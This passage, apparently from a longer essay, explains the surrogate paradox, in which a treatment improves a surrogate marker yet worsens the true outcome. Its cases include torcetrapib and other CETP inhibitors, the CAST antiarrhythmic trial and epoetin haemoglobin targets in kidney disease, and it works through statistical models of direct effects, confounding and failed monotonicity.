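Barter and colleagues found signs that the drug had other effects. Systolic blood pressure rose by 5.4 mm Hg and potassium in the blood fell, while sodium, bicarbonate and aldosterone rose. These changes are consistent with one another, because aldosterone, a hormone from the adrenal glands, makes the kidneys retain salt and lose potassium.

An off-target effect is one that a drug produces by acting on something other than its intended target, which for torcetrapib was CETP. In laboratory studies that Nurmohamed and colleagues review, torcetrapib made adrenal cells produce more aldosterone and cortisol. The drug also raised blood pressure in rats, according to the review *High-Density Lipoprotein*. Rats have no CETP, so blocking CETP cannot have caused the rise.

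Human genetics supports the same conclusion. *Cholesteryl ester transfer protein (CETP) as a drug target for cardiovascular disease* (Schmidt, Hunt and colleagues, 2021) used Mendelian randomisation, which treats inherited gene variants as a natural experiment. People whose variants gave them less CETP had slightly lower blood pressure, whereas torcetrapib raised it. The paper also compared trials of four CETP inhibitors and found that torcetrapib raised the odds of death by 56%, while evacetrapib seemed to lower them by 16%.

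This is strong evidence that torcetrapib had off-target effects, but weaker evidence that they caused the deaths. *ILLUMINATE Presented at AHA 2007* (American College of Cardiology, 2010) reports a lower death rate in patients whose blood pressure rose more, but Barter and colleagues found a higher risk of death in patients with larger falls in potassium or larger rises in bicarbonate. Neither comparison is randomised, because each divides patients by something that happened after treatment began. Salt retention is also an odd explanation for extra deaths from infection and cancer.

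Barter and colleagues called the mechanism unknown and could not rule out harm from blocking CETP itself. Nurmohamed and colleagues consider the off-target changes the most likely cause. However, some of them work for the developer of a newer CETP inhibitor and have an interest in blaming the molecule rather than its target. Which explanation is right matters little for the surrogate paradox, because harm from blocking CETP would also be a direct effect unless it came from the change in cholesterol.

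### How likely is a direct effect this large?

Pearl thought a harmful direct effect big enough to reverse the total unlikely in practice. *High-Density Lipoprotein* makes a similar argument about torcetrapib. It assumes that the rise in HDL should have cut deaths by 75% and the fall in LDL by another 25%. Off-target harm would have had to cancel both benefits and then add the observed 25% increase, which the review finds highly unlikely. (The 25% is really the increase in cardiovascular events. Deaths rose by 58%.)

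This argument depends heavily on the assumed benefit. If the two reductions multiply, the drug should have left 0.25 × 0.75, or about 19%, of the usual events. The harm would then have had to raise events nearly sevenfold to produce the observed increase, which does seem implausible. But if raising HDL does nothing and lowering LDL cuts risk by 22% per mmol/L, the figure Nurmohamed and colleagues take from other trials, torcetrapib's LDL reduction of about 0.57 mmol/L should have cut events by about 13%. The harm would then have had to raise events by only 44%.

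The same reply applies to Pearl's judgement. A harmful direct effect has to be large only if the benefit through the surrogate is large. If β were 0.1 instead of 0.5 in his model, a direct effect of −0.2 would be enough to produce the paradox.

VanderWeele attributes the deaths caused by the antiarrhythmic drugs to a direct effect. The other explanations are much less convincing. Confounding could explain why suppressing extra heartbeats saved no lives, but not why the drugs killed people. A drug that suppressed extra beats in some patients and provoked them in others might do harm, but CAST randomised only patients whose extra beats the drug had already suppressed.

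Encainide and flecainide may have caused the harm by slowing the electrical impulse through heart muscle. The drugs block the sodium channels that carry this impulse, which also suppresses the sites that fire extra beats. In muscle that is scarred or short of blood, a slow impulse can circle back and re-excite tissue it has already crossed, which can start the kind of fatal rhythm the drugs were supposed to prevent. CAST's results fit this account, because arrhythmic deaths and cardiac arrests rose more steeply than deaths overall.

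The investigators could not confirm this mechanism in the patients who died, and the drugs can also weaken the heart's contractions. Either mechanism would bypass the extra beats, so VanderWeele's explanation holds even though the exact cause is uncertain.

The direct effect in CAST must also have been large. The drugs caused a net 4.8 extra deaths per hundred patients. Suppressing extra beats cannot have saved more than 3.5 patients per hundred, because only 3.5% of the placebo group died. If we ignore chance and assume that having fewer extra beats did no harm in itself, the direct effect killed between 4.8 and 8.3 patients per hundred.

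CAST and torcetrapib show that direct effects of this size occur, but they are weak evidence of how often, because both cases are famous for having gone wrong. Such effects may be more common than Pearl expected. Buyse, Saad and colleagues point out in *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* (2022) that if a drug's lethal toxicity grows in proportion to its benefit through the surrogate, improving the surrogate may not prolong survival. Flecainide may have been such a drug, since blocking sodium channels both suppresses extra beats and slows the heart's electrical impulse, so a drug that suppressed extra beats better could also be more dangerous.

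### Why success with one drug does not carry over to the next

In Pearl's model, β depends on the disease, while α and γ depend on the drug. Suppose that β is 0.5 and that an old drug and a new one both have γ = 1, so they look identical in a trial of the surrogate. If α is 0.1 for the old drug and −0.8 for the new one, the old drug raises the outcome by 0.6 and the new one lowers it by 0.3. Even if researchers ran twenty trials of the old drug and the surrogate predicted the outcome every time, they would still know nothing about the new drug's α. Buyse and colleagues warn that even a surrogate validated in a meta-analysis of randomised trials may fail for a drug with a new mechanism.

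Even drugs that share a target can affect the true outcome differently, as the CETP inhibitors show. The cholesterol figures below are averages that Schmidt and colleagues pooled from several trials. The last column, from Nurmohamed and colleagues, gives the rate of the main cardiovascular outcome in each drug's large trial, relative to the control group.

| Drug | HDL cholesterol | LDL cholesterol | Relative rate of events |
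|---|---|---|---|
| Torcetrapib | +52% | −20% | 1.25 |
| Dalcetrapib | +29% | −1% | 1.04 |
| Evacetrapib | +132% | −37% | 1.01 |
| Anacetrapib | +130% | −38% | 0.91 |

Torcetrapib improved both cholesterol measures more than dalcetrapib did, yet it did harm, while dalcetrapib made no detectable difference. Evacetrapib and anacetrapib changed cholesterol almost equally, but only anacetrapib reduced events. That difference may be due to trial length rather than direct effects, because the evacetrapib trial stopped after a median of 26 months and anacetrapib took about three years to show a benefit.

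### What developers can know in advance

Some direct effects are visible early. Short trials showed that torcetrapib raised blood pressure before the large trial tested it. But a developer who expects a big benefit from the change in cholesterol can easily accept a rise of a few millimetres of mercury, and measuring cholesterol doesn't show whether the benefit outweighs the harm.

A second surrogate closer to the disease may not show whether a treatment helps or harms patients. *Cholesteryl Ester Transfer Protein Inhibition for Preventing Cardiovascular Events* describes a two-year trial that used ultrasound to measure the thickness of the neck arteries in 900 patients on torcetrapib or placebo. The investigators found no significant difference across 12 arterial sites, although one secondary measure was worse on the drug.

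An increase in deaths is hard to detect in a trial of that size. In torcetrapib's large trial, the torcetrapib group had 34 more deaths with a listed cause than the control group, or about 0.45% of its roughly 7,500 patients. The same excess among 450 treated patients would be two deaths, which nobody could distinguish from chance. Even if a side effect killed none of 500 treated patients, the upper 95% confidence limit on its death rate would be about 3/500, or 0.6%, which is more than torcetrapib's whole excess.

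Genetic studies can reveal some harms before any trial begins. Schmidt and colleagues found that people with genetically lower CETP had a higher risk of age-related macular degeneration, an eye disease that can destroy central vision. The large anacetrapib trial found no sign of this, so trials do not always confirm such warnings. Genetic studies also estimate only the effects a drug has through its intended target, so they could not have predicted torcetrapib's effects on the adrenal glands.

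After torcetrapib, developers had to check later CETP inhibitors for the same side effects. *Roles of peripheral lipoproteins and cholesteryl ester transfer protein* reports that dedicated blood-pressure monitoring found no clinically relevant effects. These drugs are therefore less likely to have torcetrapib's known side effects, but a new molecule can have other harmful effects.

Regulators have recently accepted some of this uncertainty. In July 2026 the European Medicines Agency's *Summary of opinion (initial authorisation) Ubeslo* (2026) recommended obicetrapib, a newer CETP inhibitor, because it lowered LDL cholesterol in two 52-week trials. It was the first drug of its class to win a regulator's backing, according to European Biotechnology's *CHMP backs first CETP inhibitor after two decades of failure*. The European Commission approved it in September, and the UK's MHRA did so in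 November (*Obicetrapib approved to lower LDL-cholesterol in adults with primary hypercholesterolaemia*, 2026).

The case for obicetrapib is stronger than the case for torcetrapib was. It relies on LDL, whose effect on heart disease is well established, and anacetrapib has shown that a drug can block CETP and reduce coronary events. Obicetrapib's own direct effect is still uncertain. The European Medicines Agency lists hypertension among its most common side effects, but such a list does not show that hypertension is more common with the drug than with a placebo. PREVAIL, the drug's cardiovascular outcomes trial, was still under way when the developer, NewAmsterdam Pharma (2026), announced the European approval.

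## When the link between surrogate and outcome is confounded

In Pearl's model, the surrogate and the outcome were associated only because the surrogate affected the outcome. A common cause can produce the same association even if the surrogate has no effect on the outcome or harms it.

### A common cause in the linear model

Let a background factor U, such as general health, affect both variables:

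S = γA + U + noise
Y = αA + βS + κU + noise

As before, γ is the effect of the treatment on the surrogate, β is the surrogate's own effect on the outcome, and α is the direct effect of the treatment on the outcome. The new coefficient κ is the effect of U on the outcome. U and the noise terms are independent and normally distributed, and a coin toss decides who gets the treatment.

Within either arm of the trial, patients whose surrogate is one unit higher have outcomes β + δ higher on average, where δ is the part of the association due to U. The size of δ depends on κ and on how closely S tracks U. If U accounts for half the variance of S within an arm, patients whose surrogate is one unit above the arm's mean are, on average, half a unit above the mean on U, so δ = κ/2.

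The treatment's effect on the outcome is still α + βγ. It does not include δ, because giving someone the drug does not change U.

Now suppose that there is no direct effect (α = 0), the treatment raises the surrogate by one unit (γ = 1), the surrogate is slightly harmful (β = −0.2), and κ = 1.4, so δ = 0.7. The treatment then lowers the outcome by 0.2. But the visible association is −0.2 + 0.7 = 0.5, and anyone who took it for the surrogate's effect would expect the treatment to raise the outcome by 0.5. A larger trial of the surrogate would only estimate the 0.5 more precisely, without revealing the mistake.

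If β is zero instead, the association rises to 0.7, but the treatment has no effect on the outcome, and a larger δ would not change that. The treatment can cause harm only if the surrogate has a negative effect on the outcome or the treatment has a harmful direct effect.

But if the surrogate has no effect on the outcome, improving it can't offset a treatment's side effects. With β = 0.5 and γ = 1, a treatment with a direct effect of −0.1 still raises the outcome by 0.4. With β = 0, the same treatment lowers the outcome by 0.1.

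### Haemoglobin targets in kidney disease

Failing kidneys make too little erythropoietin, the hormone that prompts bone marrow to produce red blood cells, so many patients with kidney disease become anaemic. Epoetin, a manufactured form of the hormone, corrects the anaemia. Doctors judge the dose by haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood, or by haematocrit, the percentage of blood volume that red cells take up.

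*Erythrocyte Stimulating Agents*, a set of tables from CMS, the agency that runs US Medicare, shows that patients with kidney failure died more often when they were more anaemic. Among those without diabetes, there were 214.7 deaths per 1,000 treatment-years at haematocrits below 27%, and 161.4 at haematocrits from 33% to 36%. Among those with diabetes, the rates were 342.7 and 234.6.

Partial correction of severe anaemia also made patients feel better and reduced their need for transfusions. The review *Hypoxia-Inducible Factor and Its Role in the Management of Anemia* explains that full correction therefore seemed to promise even more benefit. The Normal Hematocrit Trial tested this. Its investigators expected higher haemoglobin to reduce deaths and improve quality of life, according to *The health-related quality of life was not improved by targeting higher hemoglobin* (Coyne, 2012).

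*The Effects of Normal as Compared with Low Hematocrit Values* (Schwab, Bolton and colleagues, 1998) reports a trial in 1,233 dialysis patients with heart disease. The investigators assigned 618 patients to receive enough epoetin to reach a haematocrit of 42%, which is about normal, and the other 615 to a target of 30%. After 29 months, 183 patients in the normal-haematocrit group had died, compared with 150 in the other group. The investigators stopped the trial early, although the difference had not reached their planned threshold for stopping.

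Three later trials tested higher targets in patients who were not on dialysis. Their results in the table come from *Erythropoiesis-stimulating agent dosing, haemoglobin and ferritin levels in UK haemodialysis patients 2005–13*. Ratios above 1 mean more harm with the higher target, and 95% confidence intervals are in brackets.

| Trial | Patients | Targets | Result with the higher target |
|---|---|---|---|
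| Normal Hematocrit, 1998 | 1,233 | Haematocrit 42% or 30% | Death or heart attack: 1.3 (0.9 to 1.9) |
| CHOIR, 2006 | 1,432 | Haemoglobin 135 or 113 g/L | Death, heart attack, stroke or admission for heart failure: 1.34 (1.03 to 1.74) |
| CREATE, 2006 | 603 | Haemoglobin 130–150 or 105–115 g/L | No reduction in cardiovascular events |
| TREAT, 2009 | 4,038 | Haemoglobin about 130 g/L, or placebo | Death or cardiovascular event: 1.05 (0.94 to 1.17). Stroke: 1.92 (1.38 to 2.68) |

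TREAT tested darbepoetin, a longer-acting relative of epoetin. Placebo patients received it only if their haemoglobin fell below 90 g/L. The darbepoetin group had 101 strokes and the placebo group had 53.

None of the four trials found the benefit that the death rates had suggested. The evidence of harm varies and is strongest for stroke. *Increased risk of stroke with darbepoetin alfa* combined data from TREAT with data from similar patients in a second placebo-controlled trial, this one in heart failure, and again found that the drug nearly doubled the risk of stroke.

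CHOIR is less convincing than its confidence interval suggests. The higher-target group had more patients with a history of high blood pressure or bypass surgery, and more severe heart failure, according to *Time-updated patterns of hemoglobin and hematocrit and the risk of CKD progression*.

Reviews differ on whether higher targets increase deaths. *The normal hematocrit cardiac trial revisited* (2009) cites a meta-analysis of the first trial and eight later ones, which found higher mortality with higher targets. The *Renal association clinical practice guideline on Anaemia of Chronic Kidney Disease* cites pooled results that show no clear difference in deaths, though they show 24% more cardiovascular events in patients not on dialysis.

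Confounding by illness is the most likely reason for the missing benefit. Inflammation, poor nutrition and blood loss lower haemoglobin, and they are more common in patients who are close to death. Low haemoglobin is therefore partly a sign of how ill someone is, and raising it with a drug does not treat the illness.

In the Normal Hematocrit Trial, Schwab and colleagues found that patients with higher haematocrits died less often within each group, even though the group with the higher target had more deaths. The linear model would produce this pattern if β + δ were positive and α + βγ were negative.

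There are also signs of confounding in the CMS figures. If anaemia killed mainly by straining the heart, cardiac deaths should fall most steeply as haematocrit rises. Yet among patients without diabetes, the cardiac death rate was only 14% lower in the highest haematocrit band than in the lowest, while the total death rate was 25% lower. Something other than the heart must account for much of the difference in total death rates, and general illness is an obvious candidate.

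But confounding cannot explain the extra strokes. One explanation is that the drugs are themselves toxic, which would be a direct effect. In *Cardiovascular toxicity of epoetin-alfa in patients with chronic kidney disease*, McCullough, Barnhart and colleagues (2013) investigated this possibility by re-examining CHOIR's patients according to their epoetin dose and the haemoglobin they reached. Patients need more of the drug to reach a higher target, and doctors raise the dose further when a patient fails to reach it.

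Such comparisons are also confounded. The sickest patients often respond worst to epoetin, so they get the highest doses, but they would be more likely to die on any dose. *The normal hematocrit cardiac trial revisited* gives this as a reason analyses of dose have produced conflicting results.

Genetic evidence is also of limited help. *Identification and single-base gene-editing functional validation of a cis-EPO variant* (Harlow, Gandawijaya et al., 2022) found no increase in heart disease or stroke among people who inherit slightly higher levels of erythropoietin, and ruled out a rise of more than 15% in the odds of cardiovascular disease. That is reassuring about small, lifelong increases in the body's own hormone, but injections raise the hormone much further, and the patients who get them are already ill.

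The harm could also come from the haemoglobin itself. A higher concentration of red cells makes blood thicker, which may encourage clots. If so, β is negative, as in the numerical example. The lower death rates among patients with higher haematocrits do not rule this out, because a large enough δ would hide a negative β. The trials do not separate the two explanations either, because patients assigned to a higher target both received more of the drug and had more red cells. In the Normal Hematocrit Trial they also received more intravenous iron, and their dialysis became less effective.

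*Anemia in Chronic Kidney Disease*, a later review, still treats the cause as unsettled, but doctors changed their practice without settling it. After the trials, UK guidelines lowered the target to 100–120 g/L. In *An Update on the Controversies in Anemia Management in Chronic Kidney Disease*, Teehan and Benz (2011) also saw no benefit in going outside that range for patients not yet on dialysis.

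### Genetic tests of whether a surrogate causes the outcome

Since confounding can hide the sign of β, researchers need to estimate β separately from δ. Mendelian randomisation does this by using gene variants that raise or lower the surrogate. A child inherits one of each parent's two copies of a gene at random, and later illness cannot change which one. If the variant is unrelated to U and affects the outcome only through the surrogate, comparing people with and without it resembles a randomised trial of the surrogate.

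In the linear model, suppose a genetic variant raises S by 0.2 units. It then changes Y by 0.2β, so dividing the change in Y by the change in S gives β, without the confounding term δ. For example, if carriers' outcomes are 0.04 units worse, β = −0.04/0.2 = −0.2.

HDL cholesterol was an obvious surrogate to test in this way because people with low HDL tend to have other features of the metabolic syndrome, such as obesity and high blood sugar, that also raise the risk of heart disease. *Addressing dyslipidemic risk beyond LDL-cholesterol* gives this confounding as one reason observational studies reveal little about whether HDL itself protects against heart disease.

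*High HDL-Cholesterol Paradox* describes the best-known test, which Benjamin Voight and colleagues carried out in 2012. The first part used a variant of the LIPG gene, which codes for an enzyme that breaks down HDL. The enzyme is less active in people who carry the variant, so they have more HDL cholesterol. The researchers compared 20,913 people who had had a heart attack with 95,407 who had not. The second part combined 14 common variants into a genetic score for HDL and tested it in 12,482 cases and 41,331 controls.

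Neither part found clear protection. *CANHEART*, a review of the evidence on HDL, reports that carriers of the LIPG variant should have had 13% lower odds of a heart attack, based on their HDL levels. The observed odds ratio was 0.99 (95% confidence interval 0.88 to 1.11). For the genetic score, an increase of one standard deviation in HDL gave an odds ratio of 0.93 (0.68 to 1.26), compared with 0.62 in observational studies. This interval excludes the observational figure but is wide enough to include a worthwhile benefit.

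In the same test, a genetic increase of one standard deviation in LDL cholesterol roughly doubled the odds of a heart attack, a larger increase than observational studies had found. Mendelian randomisation can therefore detect a large effect of cholesterol when there is one.

The LIPG result did not replicate when *Lipid and metabolic syndrome traits in coronary artery disease* repeated the analysis with 122,733 cases of coronary disease. The paper found an odds ratio of 0.90 (0.86 to 0.95) for each copy of the variant, close to the 0.87 that Voight and colleagues had expected if HDL were protective. This weakens the claim that variants affecting HDL have no association with heart disease.

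The new figure may mean that HDL protects against heart disease after all, at least when it rises because this enzyme is less active. Or the variant may protect carriers by some other route. Geneticists call this pleiotropy, and it is the same problem as a drug's direct effect on the outcome. If the variant changes S by g and also changes Y by h through another route, the ratio estimates β + h/g instead of β.

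The drug trials favour the second reading, or at least a narrow version of the first. Evacetrapib more than doubled HDL cholesterol without reducing cardiovascular events, although its trial was fairly short. *CANHEART* adds that extended-release niacin, which raises HDL in a different way, also failed to improve outcomes. Raising HDL probably has a small effect in general, but the effect may depend on the method, in which case a single β would be too simple.

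### Surrogates that are only proxies

Some surrogates clearly don't cause the outcome. Doctors follow prostate cancer by measuring prostate-specific antigen (PSA), a protein that prostate cells release into the blood. PSA is a proxy surrogate, meaning that it tracks a cause of the outcome, in this case the cancer that can kill the patient, but doesn't affect the outcome itself. A language model's score for a chatbot's answer is also a proxy, because the score doesn't help solve the user's problem.

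The biostatistician Marshall Joffe raised this as an objection to VanderWeele's theorem in a 2013 comment. He argued that many surrogates are proxies and that the theorem's conditions give no useful guidance for them.

The difficulty lies in the condition that E(Y | a, s, u) must not fall when the treatment goes from 0 to 1. Suppose that S has no effect on Y and that U contains all their common causes. Once we know a patient's treatment and background, the surrogate then tells us nothing more about the outcome, and the condition becomes

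E(Y | A=1, u) ≥ E(Y | A=0, u) for every u

In other words, the treatment must not worsen the average outcome in any background group. But the surrogate was supposed to help determine whether the treatment does harm. The theorem remains true for proxies because its proof doesn't require S to affect Y. However, it then shows only that a treatment that harms no group on average does not harm the population on average, which we can conclude without a surrogate.

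VanderWeele replied by distinguishing three types of surrogate. A **mediator** lies on the path from treatment to outcome, as LDL cholesterol does for drugs that prevent heart attacks by lowering it. A **proxy-mediator**, such as PSA, tracks a mediator but has no effect of its own on the outcome. A **prognostic** surrogate predicts the outcome without being a mediator or tracking one. The irregular heartbeats in the earlier hypothetical example were prognostic, because they reflected damaged heart muscle that the drug did not repair. A treatment's effect on a prognostic surrogate is no reason to expect an effect on the outcome.

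For a proxy-mediator, the theorem can be useful if we apply it to the mediator M instead of to S. The treatment must then do no harm by routes that bypass M, higher values of M must not worsen the outcome, and the treatment must shift M's distribution upwards. Since the trial measures only S, VanderWeele also requires that a rise in S imply a rise in M.

This extra condition fails if the treatment can change the proxy without improving the mediator. Finasteride, a prostate drug, roughly halves PSA even in men without cancer, because it also acts on healthy prostate tissue. A fall in PSA on finasteride is therefore poor evidence that a tumour has shrunk.

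The surrogate can even move in the opposite direction from the outcome. Suppose a treatment lowers M by 0.5 units but also adds 1.5 units to S by another route. If S otherwise changes one for one with M, S will rise by one unit in the trial. If each unit of M adds 0.4 to the outcome, the outcome will fall by 0.2. Investigators can check for this by measuring M directly in some patients, for instance with a scan or a biopsy, but surrogates are popular largely because such measurements are expensive or unpleasant.

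### When a common cause makes the surrogate informative

When the surrogate S is a proxy for a mediator M, M is a common cause of S and the true outcome Y. The association between S and Y then comes entirely from M, and S would be useless as a surrogate without that association. The key question is whether the treatment changes M.

Suppose the treatment raises M by one unit, S equals M plus measurement noise, and each unit of M adds 0.5 to the outcome Y. Then the treatment raises S by 1 and Y by 0.5, although S has no effect on Y. If noise makes up half the variance of S within each arm, patients whose surrogate is one unit higher have outcomes only 0.25 higher on average. The association therefore predicts half the real benefit, but with the correct sign.

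In Pearl's notation, this treatment has β = 0 and α = 0.5, so its whole benefit counts as a direct effect. Mendelian randomisation would correctly show that S does not cause Y. Developers who dropped S for that reason would lose a useful surrogate.

Haemoglobin may be informative for some treatments and misleading for others in the same patients. Suppose a new drug reduced chronic inflammation in people with kidney disease. Their haemoglobin would probably rise, and they might also live longer, because inflammation contributes to both anaemia and death. Epoetin produces the same rise in haemoglobin without reducing the inflammation.

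## When the treatment raises the surrogate on average but not for everyone

A treatment that raises the surrogate in some people and lowers it in others can produce the surrogate paradox, even without side effects or a common cause of the surrogate and the outcome.

Distributional monotonicity, the condition that excludes this, requires that

P(S(1) > s) ≥ P(S(0) > s) for every level s

Economists call this relation first-order stochastic dominance. In the table, the surrogate has levels 0, 1 and 2. The treatment raises its mean but cuts the share of people at the top level by two thirds.

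| | Without treatment | With treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Mean surrogate value | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| Share at level 1 or above | 40% | 90% |
| Share at level 2 | 30% | 10% |

### VanderWeele's three-level example

In an example from VanderWeele's 2013 paper, the chance of a good outcome is 0 at surrogate level 0, 0.1 at level 1 and 1 at level 2, for treated and untreated people alike. The treatment therefore has no direct effect on the outcome, and there is no confounding because everyone at the same level has the same chance.

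The next table sorts people by the surrogate value they would have without the treatment, S(0), and with it, S(1).

| S(0) | S(1) | Share of people | Change in surrogate | Change in chance of a good outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 50% | +1 | +0.1 |
| 2 | 1 | 20% | −1 | −0.9 |
| 0 | 0 | 10% | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 10% | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 10% | 0 | 0 |

Half the population gains a level and a fifth loses one, so the average effect on the surrogate is 0.5 − 0.2 = +0.3. The average effect on the outcome is

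0.5 × 0.1 − 0.2 × 0.9 = −0.13

Treating a hundred people therefore costs 13 good outcomes, although the treatment raises the surrogate and a higher surrogate value is always better.

The treatment moves many people up one step from the bottom level of the surrogate, which improves their outcome slightly, and moves fewer people down one step from the top level, which worsens theirs. Both steps are one unit, so they count equally in the surrogate's mean, but the step at the top changes the outcome nine times as much as the step at the bottom.

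### How recoding the surrogate changes the sign

The labels 0, 1 and 2 are arbitrary as long as they keep the levels in order. If we relabel the levels 0, 1 and 10, the surrogate's mean is 0.1 × 1 + 0.3 × 10 = 3.1 without the treatment and 0.8 × 1 + 0.1 × 10 = 1.8 with it. The treatment now lowers the surrogate's mean by 1.3 and still lowers the outcome, so the paradox disappears even though nothing has changed for any patient. If the top level is labelled x, the effect on the mean is 0.7 − 0.2x, which is negative when x exceeds 3.5.

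Researchers often make choices like this, such as whether to analyse the amount of HIV in the blood as a raw count or as a logarithm. Suppose one patient would have 100,000 copies of the virus per millilitre without a drug and 50,000 with it, while another would have 100 without it and 10,000 with it. The drug lowers the average count from 50,050 to 30,000 but raises the average base-10 logarithm from 3.5 to about 4.35, so it looks beneficial on the first scale and harmful on the second.

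Under distributional monotonicity, relabelling the surrogate's levels without changing their order cannot turn a rise in its average into a fall. Any such relabelling is a non-decreasing function of the surrogate, and step 2 of the theorem's proof shows that the treatment cannot lower the average of any non-decreasing function of the surrogate.

The converse also holds. Suppose the treatment makes people less likely to exceed some level s of the surrogate. Then an outcome that equals 1 for everyone above s and 0 for everyone else will fall on average, even if the surrogate's mean rises. A rise in the mean therefore doesn't guarantee a benefit for every outcome that improves with the surrogate. VanderWeele and Robins credit the computer scientist Michael Wellman with showing in 1990 that stochastic dominance is necessary for positive influences to carry along a chain.

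Causal diagrams with signed arrows follow the same rule. According to *Causal Diagrams*, a guide to their use in epidemiology, an arrow gets a plus sign only if an increase in the first variable shifts the whole distribution of the second upwards or leaves it unchanged, whatever the values of the second variable's other causes. The sign of a path is the product of the signs of its arrows, so a path with any unsigned arrow has no sign. In VanderWeele's example, the arrow from A to S has no sign, so we can't infer the direction of the effect on Y from the diagram.

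Using ranks does not solve the problem, even though relabelling the values leaves their ranks unchanged. *Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* uses a rank-based measure, the chance that a randomly chosen treated person has a higher value than a randomly chosen untreated one, with ties counted as half. In VanderWeele's example that chance is 63.5% for the surrogate and 43.5% for the outcome, so the treatment still appears to improve the surrogate and worsen the outcome. The paper therefore also needs its assumption of distributional monotonicity.

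Joffe made a more effective suggestion in his 2013 comment, which was to use the whole distribution of the surrogate instead of its mean. If an earlier study has established the chance of a good outcome at each level, we can work out how many good outcomes to expect in each arm:

With treatment: 0.1 × 0 + 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.18
Without treatment: 0.6 × 0 + 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.31

The difference is −0.13, which is correct. The labels 0, 1 and 10 also worked because they are ten times the chance of a good outcome at each level. In this example, the paradox comes from poor analysis, and anyone with the right earlier data can avoid it. But the calculation relies on there being no direct effect and no confounding, and it gives the wrong answer in the next example.

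### Two groups of patients who respond in opposite ways

In 2007, Chen and colleagues illustrated the paradox with invented figures for an antiarrhythmic drug, and *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* reproduces those figures. The surrogate is 1 for a good value and 0 for a poor one, and the outcome is survival. It is a strong surrogate, meaning that the drug affects survival only through the surrogate. An unmeasured factor U divides the patients into two groups.

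| | U = 0 (30% of patients) | U = 1 (70% of patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Good surrogate value without the drug | 98% | 2% |
| Good surrogate value with the drug | 79% | 99% |
| Survival with a poor surrogate value | 0% | 98% |
| Survival with a good surrogate value | 98% | 99% |

Among 1,000 patients, the drug gives 679 more people in the larger group a good surrogate value. A good value raises their chance of survival by only one percentage point, so the drug saves about seven lives. In the smaller group, 57 patients lose a good value, and about 56 of them die because their survival depends almost completely on it. Overall, 49 more patients die, and survival falls from 97.4% to 92.5%.

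The average effects give no hint of this. The drug's effect on the surrogate is

0.3 × (0.79 − 0.98) + 0.7 × (0.99 − 0.02) = 0.622

and the surrogate's effect on survival is

0.3 × 0.98 + 0.7 × 0.01 = 0.301

Both are large and positive, yet the drug's effect on survival is −0.049.

Joffe's calculation fails here. Among untreated patients, 98.0% of those with a good surrogate value survive, compared with 97.2% of those with a poor one. Applying these rates to the treated patients gives a prediction that the drug raises survival by about 0.6 percentage points. This prediction is wrong because nearly all the untreated patients with poor values come from the group whose survival hardly depends on the surrogate. A finer description of the surrogate's distribution wouldn't help either, because the share of patients with a good value fully describes the distribution of a binary surrogate.

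The figures are extreme, but they prove that a strong surrogate with a large, genuine benefit can still give the wrong sign.

### Why the two average effects do not multiply

With a binary strong surrogate, the size of the discrepancy follows from a short calculation for one person. Let D = S(1) − S(0) be the treatment's effect on that person's surrogate, which is 1, 0 or −1. Let B be the effect on that person's outcome of having a good surrogate value instead of a poor one, and let c be the outcome with a poor value. Because the treatment works only through the surrogate,

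Y(a) = c + B × S(a)

Subtracting Y(0) from Y(1) removes c and leaves

Y(1) − Y(0) = B × D

Averaging over everyone gives the covariance formula from the discussion of definitions, now with individual people in place of background groups:

E[Y(1) − Y(0)] = E[D] × E[B] + Cov(D, B)

In Chen and colleagues' example, the product of the averages is 0.622 × 0.301 = 0.187 and the covariance is −0.236, which gives −0.049.

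The covariance is easy to compute when there are just two groups. If a share p of people belong to one of them, it equals p(1 − p) times the difference between the groups in the treatment's average effect on the surrogate, times the difference in the surrogate's average effect on the outcome. Here that is

0.7 × 0.3 × (0.97 + 0.19) × (0.01 − 0.98) = −0.236

The covariance is zero if either effect is the same for everyone, as both are in Pearl's linear model. It is also close to zero if one group is tiny, or if the people who respond most to the treatment depend on the surrogate as much as everyone else does.

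A negative covariance does not by itself reverse the sign. If the drug left the smaller group's surrogate unchanged instead of lowering it, no group would be harmed and the drug would save about seven lives per thousand. But multiplying the average effects would give 0.679 × 0.301 = 0.204, or 204 lives per thousand, which is about thirty times too many. This method can therefore badly exaggerate a benefit even where there is no paradox. The sign can reverse only if the drug lowers the surrogate in some group that a higher value helps, or raises it in some group that a higher value harms.

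Better experiments on each link would not measure the missing term. Suppose one trial randomised the drug and measured the surrogate, and another somehow set patients' surrogate values at random and measured survival. Together they could estimate 0.622 and 0.301 as precisely as anyone liked. They still would not show whether the patients who respond to the drug are the ones who need a good surrogate value, because that requires information about both effects in the same people. Imai, Keele and colleagues (2011) similarly argue in *Unpacking the Black Box of Causality* that randomising both the treatment and the intermediate variable is not enough to identify a causal mechanism in general.

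Political scientists often multiply two regression coefficients to estimate an effect that passes through an intermediate variable. Glynn (2012) warns in *The Product and Difference Fallacies for Indirect Effects* that this product can have the wrong sign even when regression estimates each average effect without bias. As a partial remedy, he recommends stratification, estimating effects separately within groups. In Chen and colleagues' example, stratifying by U would solve the problem completely, but nobody has measured U.

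### Is this confounding or a failure of monotonicity?

Statisticians classify Chen and colleagues' example in different ways. Ju and Geng attribute the surrogate paradox to unobserved confounders. *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* also gives the unmeasured confounder U as a fundamental reason for the paradox, along with the missing data on the true outcome. It argues that without U, if the surrogate is binary and strong, the treatment's average effect on the true outcome is exactly its average effect on the surrogate multiplied by the surrogate's average effect on the true outcome.

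However, the example meets the confounding condition in VanderWeele's Proposition 3. In both groups, patients with the same U do better with a good surrogate value than with a poor one. The example violates distributional monotonicity given U, because the drug lowers the chance of a good value from 98% to 79% when U = 0, even though it raises that chance from 30.8% to 93.0% in the whole population.

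Both descriptions of this example are correct, because the paradox would disappear if U were removed or if the drug did not lower the surrogate in either group. But the paradox does not require a common cause. It also occurs in VanderWeele's three-level example, which has none. The multiplication rule that holds without U is specific to binary surrogates, which have only two levels. With three or more levels, the treatment can move some people up one part of the scale and others down another part.

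Diagnosing the problem as failed monotonicity is also more useful, because the usual remedy for confounding would not help. In Chen and colleagues' population, the surrogate's own effect on the outcome is positive on average, so even a perfect Mendelian randomisation study would only make researchers more confident in the surrogate. Researchers would learn more by looking for patients whose surrogate gets worse on the drug.

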